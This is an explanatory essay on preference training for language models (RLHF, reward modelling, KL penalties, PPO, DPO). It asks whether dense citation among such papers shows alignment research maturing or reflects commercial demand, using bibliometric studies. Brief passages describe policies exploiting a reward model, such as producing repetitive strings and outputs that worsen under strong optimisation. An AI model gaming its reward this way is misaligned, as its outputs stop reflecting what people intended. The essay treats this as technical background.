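# Citation density and commercial incentives in preference training, from RLHF to direct preference optimization

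## Preference training and the argument from citations

Preference training is a family of methods for adjusting a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, using judgements about which of two or more outputs is better. Researchers tried an early form on simulated robots and video games in 2017, and developers have since used it on GPT-4, Claude and other leading assistants. There are many papers on the subject, and they cite one another heavily. A reader might infer from these citations that alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, is becoming a mature field. Whether that is true depends on what preference training does to a model and why so many people work on it.

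### From predicting text to answering people

In pretraining, developers train a language model on a very large body of writing, and it learns to estimate which token (a word or piece of a word) comes next. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, calls the result "a predictor, not an assistant". A base model, which has had only pretraining, may follow a quiz question with another quiz question, because quiz questions usually come in lists. It also reproduces the faults of its sources. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, attributes the misinformation and toxicity in base models to training on text prediction alone.

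Post-training is everything developers do after pretraining to turn the predictor into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to sample instructions and the network learns to imitate them. Preference training usually comes next. A later stage often uses verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks, such as whether the answer to a sum is correct or a piece of software passes a test. *WildTrace* (2026) describes the typical current recipe as supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization (a preference method from 2023), together with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earned a reward.

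Preference training uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, an answer that a judge preferred and an answer that the judge passed over. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, which announced the company's InstructGPT models in January 2022, includes a prompt asking for an explanation of the moon landing, in a few sentences, for a six-year-old. GPT-3, the company's earlier model, produced a string of similar requests, starting with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old," as if the prompt were the first line of a worksheet. InstructGPT's answer began "People went to the moon". OpenAI printed the two completions to compare the models, but they would make a preference pair if a judge had marked the second as better.

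Most real pairs are closer than that. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) drew most of their comparisons from a model that had already had supervised fine-tuning, so both answers would usually attempt the task. One might tell the story in words a child knows while the other brought in orbital velocity. The 40 contractors who labelled the data ranked several outputs at a time, and a ranking of four answers yields six pairs. Each pair records which answer the labeller preferred, but not why. The labeller may have liked it because it was true, simple, polite or merely longer, and the training signal does not separate these reasons.

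In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents from human comparisons. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to language models in 2019, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues to summaries in 2020, and Ouyang and colleagues to instructions of every kind in 2022. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and Christiano is an author of all four papers. In December 2022, the AI company Anthropic published constitutional AI, in which a model supplies some of the judgements. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published direct preference optimization, or DPO, in 2023, and many variants followed, including IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) surveyed more than 50 papers in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* and called the resulting landscape "bewildering".

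### Alignment and capabilities

A model's capabilities are what it can do, such as reasoning, coding or recalling facts. Alignment is whether the model does what people intend and can safely endorse. A change counts as alignment progress only if it improves the model's behavior more than greater ability alone would.

Ouyang and colleagues used a related definition, in which an aligned model acts on the user's intention, both explicit (carry out the instruction) and implicit (stay truthful, avoid bias and harm). They acknowledged that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of particular people, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values. The working definition has a second half because a user can also intend something that nobody else would endorse.

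InstructGPT shows why one change can affect both alignment and capabilities. Labellers preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The small network had the same architecture, and its only advantage was its training on human data, which suggests that it made better use of less ability. That looks like alignment, but the gain would also appear on a capabilities test made up of plain requests. GPT-3 could often summarise code or answer questions about it, but it needed more careful prompting, and a user without that skill would have concluded that the model couldn't do the task.

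Truthfulness is harder still to attribute to either ability or conduct. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Reading the text more closely, which is an ability, would lower that rate, but so would a stronger tendency to keep to the text, which is a matter of conduct. The percentages don't distinguish between the two. Ability and conduct can also move in opposite directions. The same training lowered scores on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation from French, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues called an "alignment tax". They recovered much of it by mixing some of the original text prediction back into the training.

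Preference tuning has mixed goals. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of preference datasets, gives helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty and style as examples. A company selling an assistant would pay for helpfulness and style even if it had no interest in alignment.

### Why anyone asks how mature a field is

A mature field has shared problems, accepted methods and tests, and results that others can rely on. People choosing a career or a grant want to know whether a field is mature, because the value of one more researcher may depend on it. Much of the argument about this comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

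The usual assumption there is diminishing returns: people take the best opportunities first, so each newcomer adds less. *Concave and convex altruism* sets out a simple version. Let $S$ be the value of solving the whole problem, $T$ a measure of how readily it yields to effort, and $R$ the resources already committed. If total impact is $S \times T \times \ln R$, then the impact of one more unit is the derivative,

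$$\frac{S \times T}{R}.$$

On this model, when a field grows from 100 researchers to 1,000, an additional researcher contributes a tenth as much as before. Crowding is therefore a reason to choose a different field.

The philosopher William MacAskill disputed the assumption in a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. He argued that returns follow an S-shaped curve, with a slow start, a steep middle and a flat end. He used AI as an example. If nobody had ever studied or discussed its risks, people who suddenly became alarmed about them would have had no idea what to do, and the first efforts would have gone into finding out where anyone could contribute. *A cause can be too neglected* (saulius, 2020) lists the difficulties of such a start: researchers must build up knowledge from nothing, a new organisation consists entirely of beginners, and funders have never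 heard of the problem. Feng adds that benefits grow with the number of adopters and that skill improves with practice, and calls the three parts of the curve the lag, growth and maturity phases.

Feng's last label needs care because it refers to the stretch where returns flatten. A field can have accepted methods and reliable results well before then, when returns are just starting to rise steeply. A prospective researcher with good evidence of maturity in this ordinary sense could therefore conclude that the lag is probably over, but not whether the most productive years are ahead or behind.

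Writers disagree about how common S-shaped returns are. In *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the charity 80,000 Hours holds that diminishing returns are the norm for whole problem areas. It says increasing returns might occur at very small scales, but doubts even that. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* gives a reason to be cautious about that norm. In a competitive market, a firm with increasing returns expands until they run out, so economists can expect surviving firms to have diminishing or constant returns. Research has no such reliable mechanism, because donors can seldom tell that a field is on the steep part of its curve and may not respond if they can.

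A commenter replied that studies of innovation do find diminishing returns. The post's author objected that those studies count the researchers needed to double an output, not to add a fixed amount. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, yet each researcher now adds about 58,000 times as many transistors. It is unclear which count is right for alignment, because there is no agreed unit for measuring it. The case for a slow start is persuasive as a general account of new fields, but none of these arguments is based on measured returns to alignment research.

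The field's place on any curve also depends on what counts as alignment research. In the discussion around *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, one view is that general AI research has contributed significantly to alignment, and the opposing view is that alignment probably needs people who focus on it. Preference training is an obvious border case. Alignment research looks large and well advanced if preference training is included, and smaller and younger if it isn't.

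Citations are used as a measure of progress because they are easy to count, while progress itself is hard to measure. In a 2021 comment on the post by saulius, Arepo placed AI research at the far left of the curve, on the grounds that nobody was yet building anything like dangerous AI and so papers only informed more papers. That reason is now out of date, and preference training in particular shapes products in daily use. But the comment still shows how citation counts can mislead, because papers that inform only other papers will cite one another, even in the flattest part of the lag phase.

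### The argument and its rival

Written out, the inference from citations to maturity has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Papers on preference training build densely on one another.
2. Dense building is a sign of maturity.
3. Preference training is alignment research.
4. So alignment research, or part of it, is maturing.

Counting citations can settle part of premise 1. Anyone can compute citation density, which is the number of citation links within a set of papers divided by the number possible. The claim that later papers build on earlier ones is stronger, because it requires that the later work could not have been done without the earlier, and authors also cite out of courtesy or to name a competitor. Premise 2 is a generalisation about how fields develop, and it fails if young or stagnant fields often have equally dense citations. The words "or part of it" in the conclusion also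 matter, because even if every premise is true, progress in preference training is weak evidence about, for instance, research on detecting deception by a model.

The history of the method supports premise 3. The InstructGPT paper was a project of OpenAI's alignment team. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at the company, told Axios that predicting the next word is "very different" from safely and effectively doing the task a user wants (*An AI to follow instructions*, 2022). Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, gave a longer-term reason in the same article. He said that as AI systems become more powerful, it will matter more that they follow their operators' intentions, including the unstated ones.

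The rival explanation is that commercial demand would produce the same citation density whether or not alignment advanced. The same events can also support this explanation, because a firm that cared only about sales would have had good reason to run the InstructGPT project. OpenAI described InstructGPT as the first application of its alignment research to its product, and made the new models the default for paying customers. Fortune (2022) reported that the company had an alignment problem with its "sole commercial product", which often failed to write what users wanted. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from customers who had tried earlier versions on a public test page, and judged success mainly on prompts from other customers. Text generation made up 45.6% of the prompts in the comparison data, and brainstorming another 11.2%.

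Such a firm's competitors would also want the method and would look for cheaper versions, which academics without a large company's budget would want even more. Each new version would need to be compared with the last, and each comparison would add a citation. Demand for better assistants would therefore produce dense citations, whether or not there was any improvement in what people could safely endorse.

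The rival does not require that alignment stood still, since customers' money may have paid for real alignment progress along the way. Its target is the step from density to maturity. Let $D$ be the observed density, $M$ the hypothesis that alignment research is maturing, and $C$ the hypothesis that demand drives the work while alignment stays where it was. The density favours $M$ over $C$ only so far as the ratio

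$$\frac{P(D \mid M)}{P(D \mid C)}$$

exceeds 1. If demand alone makes dense citation nearly as likely as maturity does, the ratio is close to 1 and the count barely moves the odds. Evidence that could move them would have to differ between the two cases, such as gains in honesty where customers would rather hear something pleasant.

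## What a dense citation network shows

The argument from citations works only if dense citing is more common in mature fields than in immature ones. Historians, sociologists and statisticians have studied versions of this claim since the 1960s. They found measures that separate physics from literary criticism fairly well, but it is much harder to tell a field that accumulates knowledge from one whose researchers cite each other out of habit.

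### Counting links

Suppose a set contains $n$ papers in order of publication. Each paper can cite only those before it, so the second has one possible link, the third has two, and the whole set has $n(n-1)/2$. If $L$ of these links exist, the citation density is

$$d = \frac{L}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Ten papers have 45 possible citation links. If the first paper introduces a method and the other nine all cite it but not one another, there are nine links and a density of 9/45, or 0.2. A chain in which each paper cites only its immediate predecessor has the same number of links and the same density, but an error in the third paper could affect the seven that follow. When the later papers cite only the first, any of them could be removed without affecting the rest. Fifty variants of DPO that all cited the original paper but not one another would have this pattern.

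The longest path through the network does distinguish the two cases, since it has one step in the first and nine in the second. Long paths seem to be rare, even among the descendants of famous papers. *Scientific X-ray* traced the ideas in 71,431 works with at least 1,000 citations each, and for 99% of them the line of inheritance hardly ever exceeded six steps. For 31%, the depth was zero.

Density also depends on the size of the set. If each paper cites about $k$ others in the set, then $L$ is roughly $kn$ and the density is roughly $2k/(n-1)$. With ten such references per paper, a literature of 100 papers has a density of about 0.20 and a literature of 1,000 has about 0.02. A young, small field will therefore look denser than a large, established one even if papers in both cite at the same rate.

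Reference lists have also been growing. *Research Explosion* (He, Sun and Lu, 2023) examined 60.8 million papers and found that the typical number of references rose between 1960 and 2015. *Past, Present, and Future of Citation Practices in HCI* (Oppenlaender, 2024) traces one such increase to a 2016 change in editorial policy at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. The number has risen every year since, and if this continues, the average CHI paper in 2030 will have almost 130 references. Longer lists create more links even if papers don't build more on earlier work.

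The most awkward case for premise 2 is the literature on N-rays, a form of radiation that did not exist. The French physicist Prosper-René Blondlot reported discovering them in 1903. Other physicists at first confirmed his finding, and about 200 papers followed. In 1965 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price plotted every citation among those papers. Griffith (1988), in *Derek Price's Puzzles*, reports that most papers in the plot cited only the 50 or so before them, and that review papers periodically summarized earlier work. The first dozen papers had especially dense links, which Price took to be normal for a new field. N-rays were in fact an artifact of poor laboratory controls, and Griffith points out that the literature was so self-contained because it had no connection to anything real outside it.

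N-rays are a single, short-lived case, but they show that researchers can produce the citation pattern of an active young science without accumulating any knowledge, at least for a while.

### The case for reading citations as accumulation

Price still believed that citations could reveal how a field grows. In a 1970 paper he took up the idea that science, unlike other scholarship, is cumulative. He meant that new findings in science fit into a tightly integrated structure, not just that science grows, since the humanities also grow and have their own specialties and fashions. *Science and its significant other* (Franssen and Wouters, 2017), a history of how citation researchers have portrayed the humanities, quotes his description of a cumulative subject as one trying "to grow from the skin rather than from the body". Researchers in such a subject work at a front made up of recent results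 and rarely need to go back to the archive.

Price's index is the percentage of references that are no more than five years old. *Measuring Research Difficulty of Academic Papers* (2026), which still uses the index, gives the example of a 2010 paper with 20 references, 15 of them from the previous five years, for an index of 75%. *Has Price's dream come true?* (Wouters and Leydesdorff, 1994) reports that Price expected an index of 22% to 39% where authors had no special preference for recent work, and 75% to 80% in a field that was all research front and no archive. Across 162 journals, he found 60% to 70% in physics and biochemistry, around 42% in the social sciences and 10% to 30% in the humanities. This matched most people's intuitions about which subjects are hard sciences, and Price considered it perhaps his most important finding.

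Much of the work on preference training appears in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. NLP scores well on this scale. *SciEvo* (2024), a dataset of two million papers, reports that about 62% of NLP citations go to work from the previous five years, which is within Price's range for physics. But *SciEvo* describes this as a symptom of "citation amnesia", because only about 17% of citations go to work more than ten years old. A field can have a high index because its researchers have absorbed the older results or because they have forgotten them.

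Fast growth also raises the index without any help from a research front. If a literature doubles every $t$ years and authors cite all existing papers evenly, the share of references from the last five years is

$$1 - 2^{-5/t}.$$

A doubling time of 13.5 years, Price's estimate for science as a whole, gives 23%, close to the bottom of his range for fields with no preference for recent work. Seven years gives 39%, the top of that range, and two years gives 82%, higher than his figure for a field that consists entirely of research front. The index also can't yet distinguish active use of DPO from ritual mention, because DPO dates from 2023 and every citation of it or its variants is still recent.

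In 1978, Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Lorraine Dietrich corrected for the size of each literature. They had a good theoretical reason to expect the index to work, because researchers in a field that quickly absorbs its earlier results don't have to return to first principles, which makes new discoveries more likely. But Franssen and Wouters recount that the three found little difference between the natural and social sciences, and that journals within one field differed more than the fields did. Only two journals of English literature clearly differed from the rest, with very low scores. Cole, Cole and Dietrich concluded that the measure might distinguish scientific literatures from others, but perhaps not more developed sciences from less developed ones. Premise 2 depends on the measure making the second distinction, since nobody doubts that preference training is technical research.

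The study of citations is a closely connected field without a research front. Wouters and Leydesdorff analysed 779 items from *Scientometrics*, a journal specialising in the field. Of the 181 authors who had published there more than once, 130 cited one another, and the citation network was highly cohesive. Yet the average Price index was 43%, similar to that of a social science, and the analysis found no sign of a research front or a single paradigm. Almost two decades later, *Information Metrics (iMetrics)* (2012) found 43% again. The community had held together, but its citation pattern had not moved closer to that of physics.

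The sociologist Randall Collins gave a more demanding account in 1994. He asked why the natural sciences since the 17th century have made discoveries quickly and reached agreement on them, while the social sciences have not. He answered that the natural sciences are "rapid discovery" sciences, which have two features. One is consensus about problems and methods, so that researchers gain more prestige by moving on to something new than by disputing old results. The other is a lineage of research technology, in which people modify their predecessors' equipment or techniques and so produce new phenomena. Empirical research alone was not enough, because it existed long before the 17th century.

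Collins's account provides a mechanism for premise 2. If researchers inherit working techniques from one another, their citations will be dense because later work depends on earlier work. The account also suggests checking whether authors take techniques from the papers they cite and whether they have stopped arguing over the basics.

### What authors use citations for

In *Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field*, Jurgens, Kumar and colleagues (2016) looked for this in NLP by sorting citations into seven functions. Two trained annotators labelled every citation in 52 randomly chosen papers, along with 533 further passages, many of which the researchers had picked by keyword to find more of the rarer functions.

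| Function | What the citing paper does | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Gives relevant information about the area | 1,021 |
| Uses | Takes data, a method or a tool from the cited work | 365 |
| Comparison or contrast | States a similarity or a difference | 344 |
| Motivation | Shows why the data, goal or method is needed | 98 |
| Future | Names a possible next step | 68 |
| Continuation | Carries on the same authors' earlier work | 51 |
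| Extends | Changes or adds to the cited data or method | 22 |

More than half of the 1,969 citations only supply background, and about 1% extend the work they cite. The annotators also recorded whether each citation was essential to understanding the paper's contribution or only positioned the paper among others. About a quarter were essential, including nearly all the "uses" citations, 23% of comparisons and none of the background citations. A density calculation counts every citation equally, so roughly three in four links in this sample would not show that the later paper needed the earlier one.

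Extensions are very rare in NLP citations, but reusing a dataset or an algorithm is also a way of building on earlier work, and it fits Collins's idea of a lineage of technology better than a small amendment does. Authors may also have reasons not to advertise an extension. Jurgens and colleagues found that papers with more "uses" citations later received more citations, while citing work to extend it brought no significant benefit. They suspect that readers see a declared extension as incremental.

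To cover the whole field, the team trained a classifier on 3,083 labelled citations, some of them from an earlier dataset. Its accuracy was modest. It scored 0.592 overall, and 0.498 when each of the seven functions counted equally, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Labelling every citation as background would have scored 0.331 and 0.071. The classifier also misses some cases of real use, which matters particularly here. An author may write that a new dataset builds on an older one but cite the older one only in the next sentence, which describes it in general terms. The classifier tends to label that citation as background.

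The researchers then ran the classifier on 21,474 papers from nearly 40 years of NLP, which contained 134,127 citations to other papers in the collection. The share of citations that only positioned a paper fell over time (the correlation with the year was −0.446), and the share used for comparison and contrast fell much more steadily (−0.899). Citations to work that a paper used became more common. Authors also increasingly used the same few works and compared their own work with them. In 1991, papers on parsing (working out the grammatical structure of sentences) compared their work with a scattered group of earlier papers, none of which was cited more than three times that year. By 2000, most comparisons were with a small core of papers. Jurgens and colleagues concluded that NLP had shifted towards rapid discovery science, in which authors had less need to defend their problems and methods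 and built on a shared line of techniques.

This is the best evidence for premise 2, because it comes from the neighbouring field and covers how papers use their citations. Its weak point is the inference from fewer comparisons to more agreement. Authors might compare less because they agree on what counts as a good result, or because they have become less careful. They might also have moved their comparisons from sentences into tables of scores, where a classifier trained on sentences would miss them. The classifier's errors would have little effect on the trends if they stayed constant for 40 years, but writing habits change, and the study cannot rule out that the error rate changed with them.

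The same data also show the effect of a change in formatting rules. Until 2010, the main NLP conferences counted references towards a paper's page limit. When they stopped, the share of positioning citations rose slightly between 2009 and 2011, despite its long decline. With unlimited space for references, authors had added proportionally more of the ones their papers could do without. A change in formatting rules can therefore make a literature denser, mostly by adding the links that carry the least information about which earlier work a paper builds on.

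Outside NLP, the gap between citing and using is also large. In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) studied 522,248 papers that cited foundation models, which are large pretrained models that people can adapt to many tasks. They separated papers that ran or customised a model from those that only mentioned one. Over five years, counting citations overestimated adoption by 160%, so for every 100 papers that had adopted a model, counting citations would have given 260. Methods known only to specialists probably attract fewer passing mentions, but RLHF and DPO, like foundation models, are famous.

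### Criticism and its absence

A cumulative field also has to discard mistakes, so it matters how often authors cite a paper to disagree with it. *Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,746 papers from three major NLP conferences of 2025, with about 133,000 citations. In the human-written text, 21% of citations supported the cited work, 19% contrasted with it and 60% only mentioned it. A language model assigned these labels, which agreed moderately well with the majority view of three human annotators.

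The 19% may overstate how critical the citations are, because the category includes both contradictory findings and every baseline, meaning an existing method whose score the new paper tries to beat. Reporting a higher score than a rival is a much weaker form of criticism than showing that the rival's result was wrong. Because the field relies on benchmarks, a large part of the 19% could be score comparisons.

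The researchers placed authors in a network with about 20 million co-authorship links and found that people often cite those close to them, especially when the citation is supportive. Some of this is to be expected, because collaborators work on related problems and know each other's results. But a tight cluster of supportive citations may also partly reflect who knows whom.

In the study's main experiment, the researchers removed each citation sentence and asked six language models to write a replacement, given the surrounding sentences, the section heading and the paper's title. The models produced contrasting citations only 10.7% to 17.2% of the time. Where the human author had drawn a contrast, the models kept it in 35% to 51% of cases and turned it into support in 12.5% to 31%. They also chose works with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those the human authors had chosen. Human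 authors tended to direct their contrasts at newer and less famous papers, so the models were losing disagreement where a field is sorting out its latest results.

Researchers writing with a model don't usually have it fill an isolated gap, and an author who has a criticism to make can ask for it. The six models, which included GPT-5.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are also well behind the current ones. The human baseline probably includes some model-written text, because some authors in 2025 were already drafting with these tools. But if the tendency persists in newer models, more of the links in recent literature will be polite references to papers that everyone already cites. Citation density would stay high or rise, while readers would learn less from the citations about what had survived criticism.

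### Consensus or congestion

Jurgens and colleagues took the concentration of citations on a few core papers as a sign of consensus. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, saw the same pattern in many other fields but considered it a sign of trouble. They analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects, comparing years when a field published few papers with years when it published many.

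In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers collected 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. The share of the least-cited half fell from 43.7% to slightly above 20%. The ranking of leading papers was also more stable in larger fields. Across all fields, the correlation between consecutive years' rankings of the 50 most-cited papers was 0.25 at 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 at 100,000. In very large fields, the most-cited papers kept their citations from year to year, while papers just outside the top 1% lost about 17%.

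Chu and Evans propose two mechanisms. Readers and reviewers who face too many papers judge each new one by its relation to works they already know, so authors learn to cite those works as a kind of badge. New ideas also arrive so quickly that they crowd each other out before any can spread. In the small fields of 1980, a paper that became one of the most cited typically took nine years to do so, as people gradually came across it. In the largest fields it took under a year, too short for readers to have found the paper by following references.

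They also measured disruption. A paper is disruptive if later authors who cite it tend to stop citing its predecessors, and developmental if they go on citing both. In fields publishing 1,000 papers a year, 49% of papers fell on the disruptive side, compared with 13% in fields publishing 100,000. A dense network would form easily where most papers are developmental, because each new paper keeps the old references and adds its own.

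Both readings of a fixed canon predict the same citations. A small field might explore several directions, settle on a productive foundation and grow because of it, so its stable list of leading papers would reflect success. Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, concede that they cannot rule this out directly. They found that a tenfold increase in annual papers raised the year-to-year correlation by 0.09 after controlling for calendar year, and that about 15 years of ageing had a similar effect. The same individual authors also shifted their citations towards the canon when their field grew, which is hard to explain by a change of generations. Size and age therefore each seem to matter in their own right, and preference training has been growing and ageing at the same time.

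*The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900-2007* (2008), however, found that citations across science as a whole became less concentrated over the century and that the share of uncited papers fell. This finding and the results above may both be right, because a trend across all of science can differ from the effect of crowding inside one field.

Kedrick, Levitskaya and Funk (2022), in *Conceptual structure and the growth of scientific knowledge*, mapped concepts rather than citations, linking two concepts whenever they appeared in the same abstract, across about 580,000 physics articles and two million in the social sciences. Each subfield had one or more cores of closely connected central concepts. Papers were more disruptive in subfields with fewer cores. In physics, where the researchers could also measure agreement, abstracts from such subfields used more words that signal consensus,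 such as "agree". Disruption was also more common where the concepts in the core kept changing, but that turnover fell by 16% to 33% over the decades, depending on the field. These are correlations, and counting words is a crude way to measure consensus. Still, the findings suggest that a shared core is compatible with discovery, and that a core that no longer changes is a sign of stagnation.

### Telling accumulation from habit

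Use is the easiest sign of accumulation to check. A reader can ask whether the later paper uses the earlier paper's code, data or theorem, and whether the later work would have been possible without the earlier paper. Collins's lineages of technology consist of such dependencies. But engineers also inherit tools, so a commercially driven field could have many of these dependencies too. Evidence of use therefore supports premise 2 but not premise 3.

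Extension requires more, because the later work must change something and report the effect. In the chain of ten papers, the tenth paper's method would do something that the first's could not, and the papers in between would show how that came about. A new variant that beats the original method on one benchmark, but that no later paper adopts, adds a citation to the network but does not extend any chain.

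Replication means that people with no stake in a result obtain it again with their own equipment or code. It is useful evidence only if the attempt could have failed and someone would have published the failure. Early confirmation by enthusiasts is not enough, since several physicists reported seeing N-rays, which do not exist.

The last sign is abandonment, which citation counts measure poorly. A discredited paper can collect background citations for years, and a method that nobody runs any more may still appear as a baseline in results tables. Finding abandonment therefore requires looking at what researchers have stopped doing and whether they gave a reason. In the N-ray literature, the reason came in a letter to *Nature* explaining the errors in laboratory technique. Only a handful of papers appeared after that, and they were already too far along in publication to withdraw.

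## Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In RLHF, people compare outputs, a network learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the policy (the model being improved) to produce outputs that the network scores highly. Researchers developed the method in five main papers between 2017 and 2022. They recorded what they borrowed and changed, so a reader can check whether each paper's advance depended on the one before.

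### Turning comparisons into a score

People find it easier to compare two outputs than to score each one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found that people were also much more consistent when comparing outputs. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, first asked for ratings from 1 to 10 but abandoned them because two good labellers would often use the scale differently, and their ratings drifted as the model changed.

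Reinforcement learning needs a score for every output, and no team of people could score millions of outputs. A reward model supplies these scores instead. Developers usually make one by copying a language model and replacing its last layer, which predicts the next token, with a layer that produces a single number.

To fit the reward model to human choices, developers need a rule that connects scores with preferences. They use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y_w$ the answer that the judge preferred, $y_l$ the other answer and $r$ the reward. The model gives the probability of the judge's choice as

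$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, it minimises the loss

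$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Suppose the reward model scores the preferred answer 1.5 and the other 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability of the judge's choice is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the judge had chosen the other answer, the predicted probability of that choice would have been 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Training would have changed the scores much more, because the gradient grows with the size of the mistake.

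Only the difference between scores affects the loss. Rewards of 101.5 and 100.5 would fit this judgement equally well, and two terrible answers could differ by the same amount. A reward therefore measures an answer's quality only relative to other answers. Ouyang and colleagues afterwards shifted the scores so that answers written by their labellers averaged 0.

The formula also assumes that all judges share one scale, and treats disagreement between them as noise. Christiano and colleagues further assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since people make some mistakes even when one option is obviously better.

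### Maximising the reward without drifting

The policy starts as a copy of the reference model. It receives a prompt, writes an answer and gets a score from the reward model, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. But the reward model has learned from a limited range of outputs, so its scores for very different ones are unreliable. Ziegler and colleagues used an automatic sentiment score to reward cheerful continuations of book passages. Without a constraint to keep it close to the reference model, the policy produced strings such as "easily easily easily!"

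The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta u, \qquad u = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy is four times as likely as the reference model to give an answer, the logarithm of the ratio is 1.39. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty lowers the answer's reward by 0.14.

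The average of this logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it rises as the policy concentrates on answers that the reference model would rarely have given. The whole objective is then to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

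In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used the penalty to discourage the policy from settling on a single kind of answer and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. They also found that optimizing a policy too strongly against a reward model eventually makes its outputs worse.

Ziegler and colleagues give the exact solution to the penalised problem:

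$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The best policy reweights the answers that the reference model could already give. If the reference model gives two answers equally often, and their rewards are 1.5 and 0.5, then with $\beta = 1$ the best policy gives the first answer 2.7 times as often as the second. With $\beta = 0.1$, it gives the first answer about 22,000 times as often.

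Developers have chosen very different strengths for the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used 0.001. The divergence in their runs usually stayed below 100, so the penalty rarely reached 0.1, and they thought it might be unnecessary. These coefficients are not strictly comparable because each team scaled its rewards differently.

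### Proximal policy optimization

The formula gives the ideal policy, but nobody can compute it directly because there are too many possible answers. Developers instead approach this policy in small steps. In the language papers, they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017).

In each round of PPO, the policy answers a batch of prompts and the reward model scores the answers. Another network, the value function, estimates how much reward to expect at each point in an answer. The advantage is the outcome minus this estimate. Training then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one.

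The difficulty is choosing how far to move. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, describes the aim as the largest improvement the current data allow without a step so big that performance collapses. The batch came from the old policy, and it becomes a poor guide once the new policy behaves very differently. PPO therefore follows the ratio $q_t$ between each token's new and old probability, and maximises the average of

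$$\min\big(q_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(q_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big),$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. If a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.10, raising it to 0.12 improves the objective, but raising it further gains nothing. The limit applies only to improvements. If an update has moved a token's probability in the wrong direction, the objective still counts the full damage.

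Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping averaged 0.82, and the best version that used a KL penalty instead averaged 0.74. With neither, the average was −0.39.

The penalty in RLHF is still useful alongside clipping, because clipping only limits how far the policy moves within each round. Over many rounds, small changes could still take the policy a long way from the reference model.

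PPO appeared in July 2017, a month after the paper by Christiano and colleagues, but did not involve human feedback. It was tested on robots and Atari games with ordinary scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an overview of the field, quoted an OpenAI post that called PPO the company's default algorithm because of "its ease of use and good performance". Ziegler and colleagues used the version in OpenAI's code library for their work on text. PPO is the kind of inherited equipment Collins had in mind, although it came from general machine learning rather than alignment research.

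The method also required a lot of computation. Training involves the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function, and Stiennon and colleagues made the policy, reward model and value function equally large. Their reinforcement learning run with 6.7 billion parameters took about 320 GPU-days, or most of a year on a single graphics processor.

### From simulated robots to text

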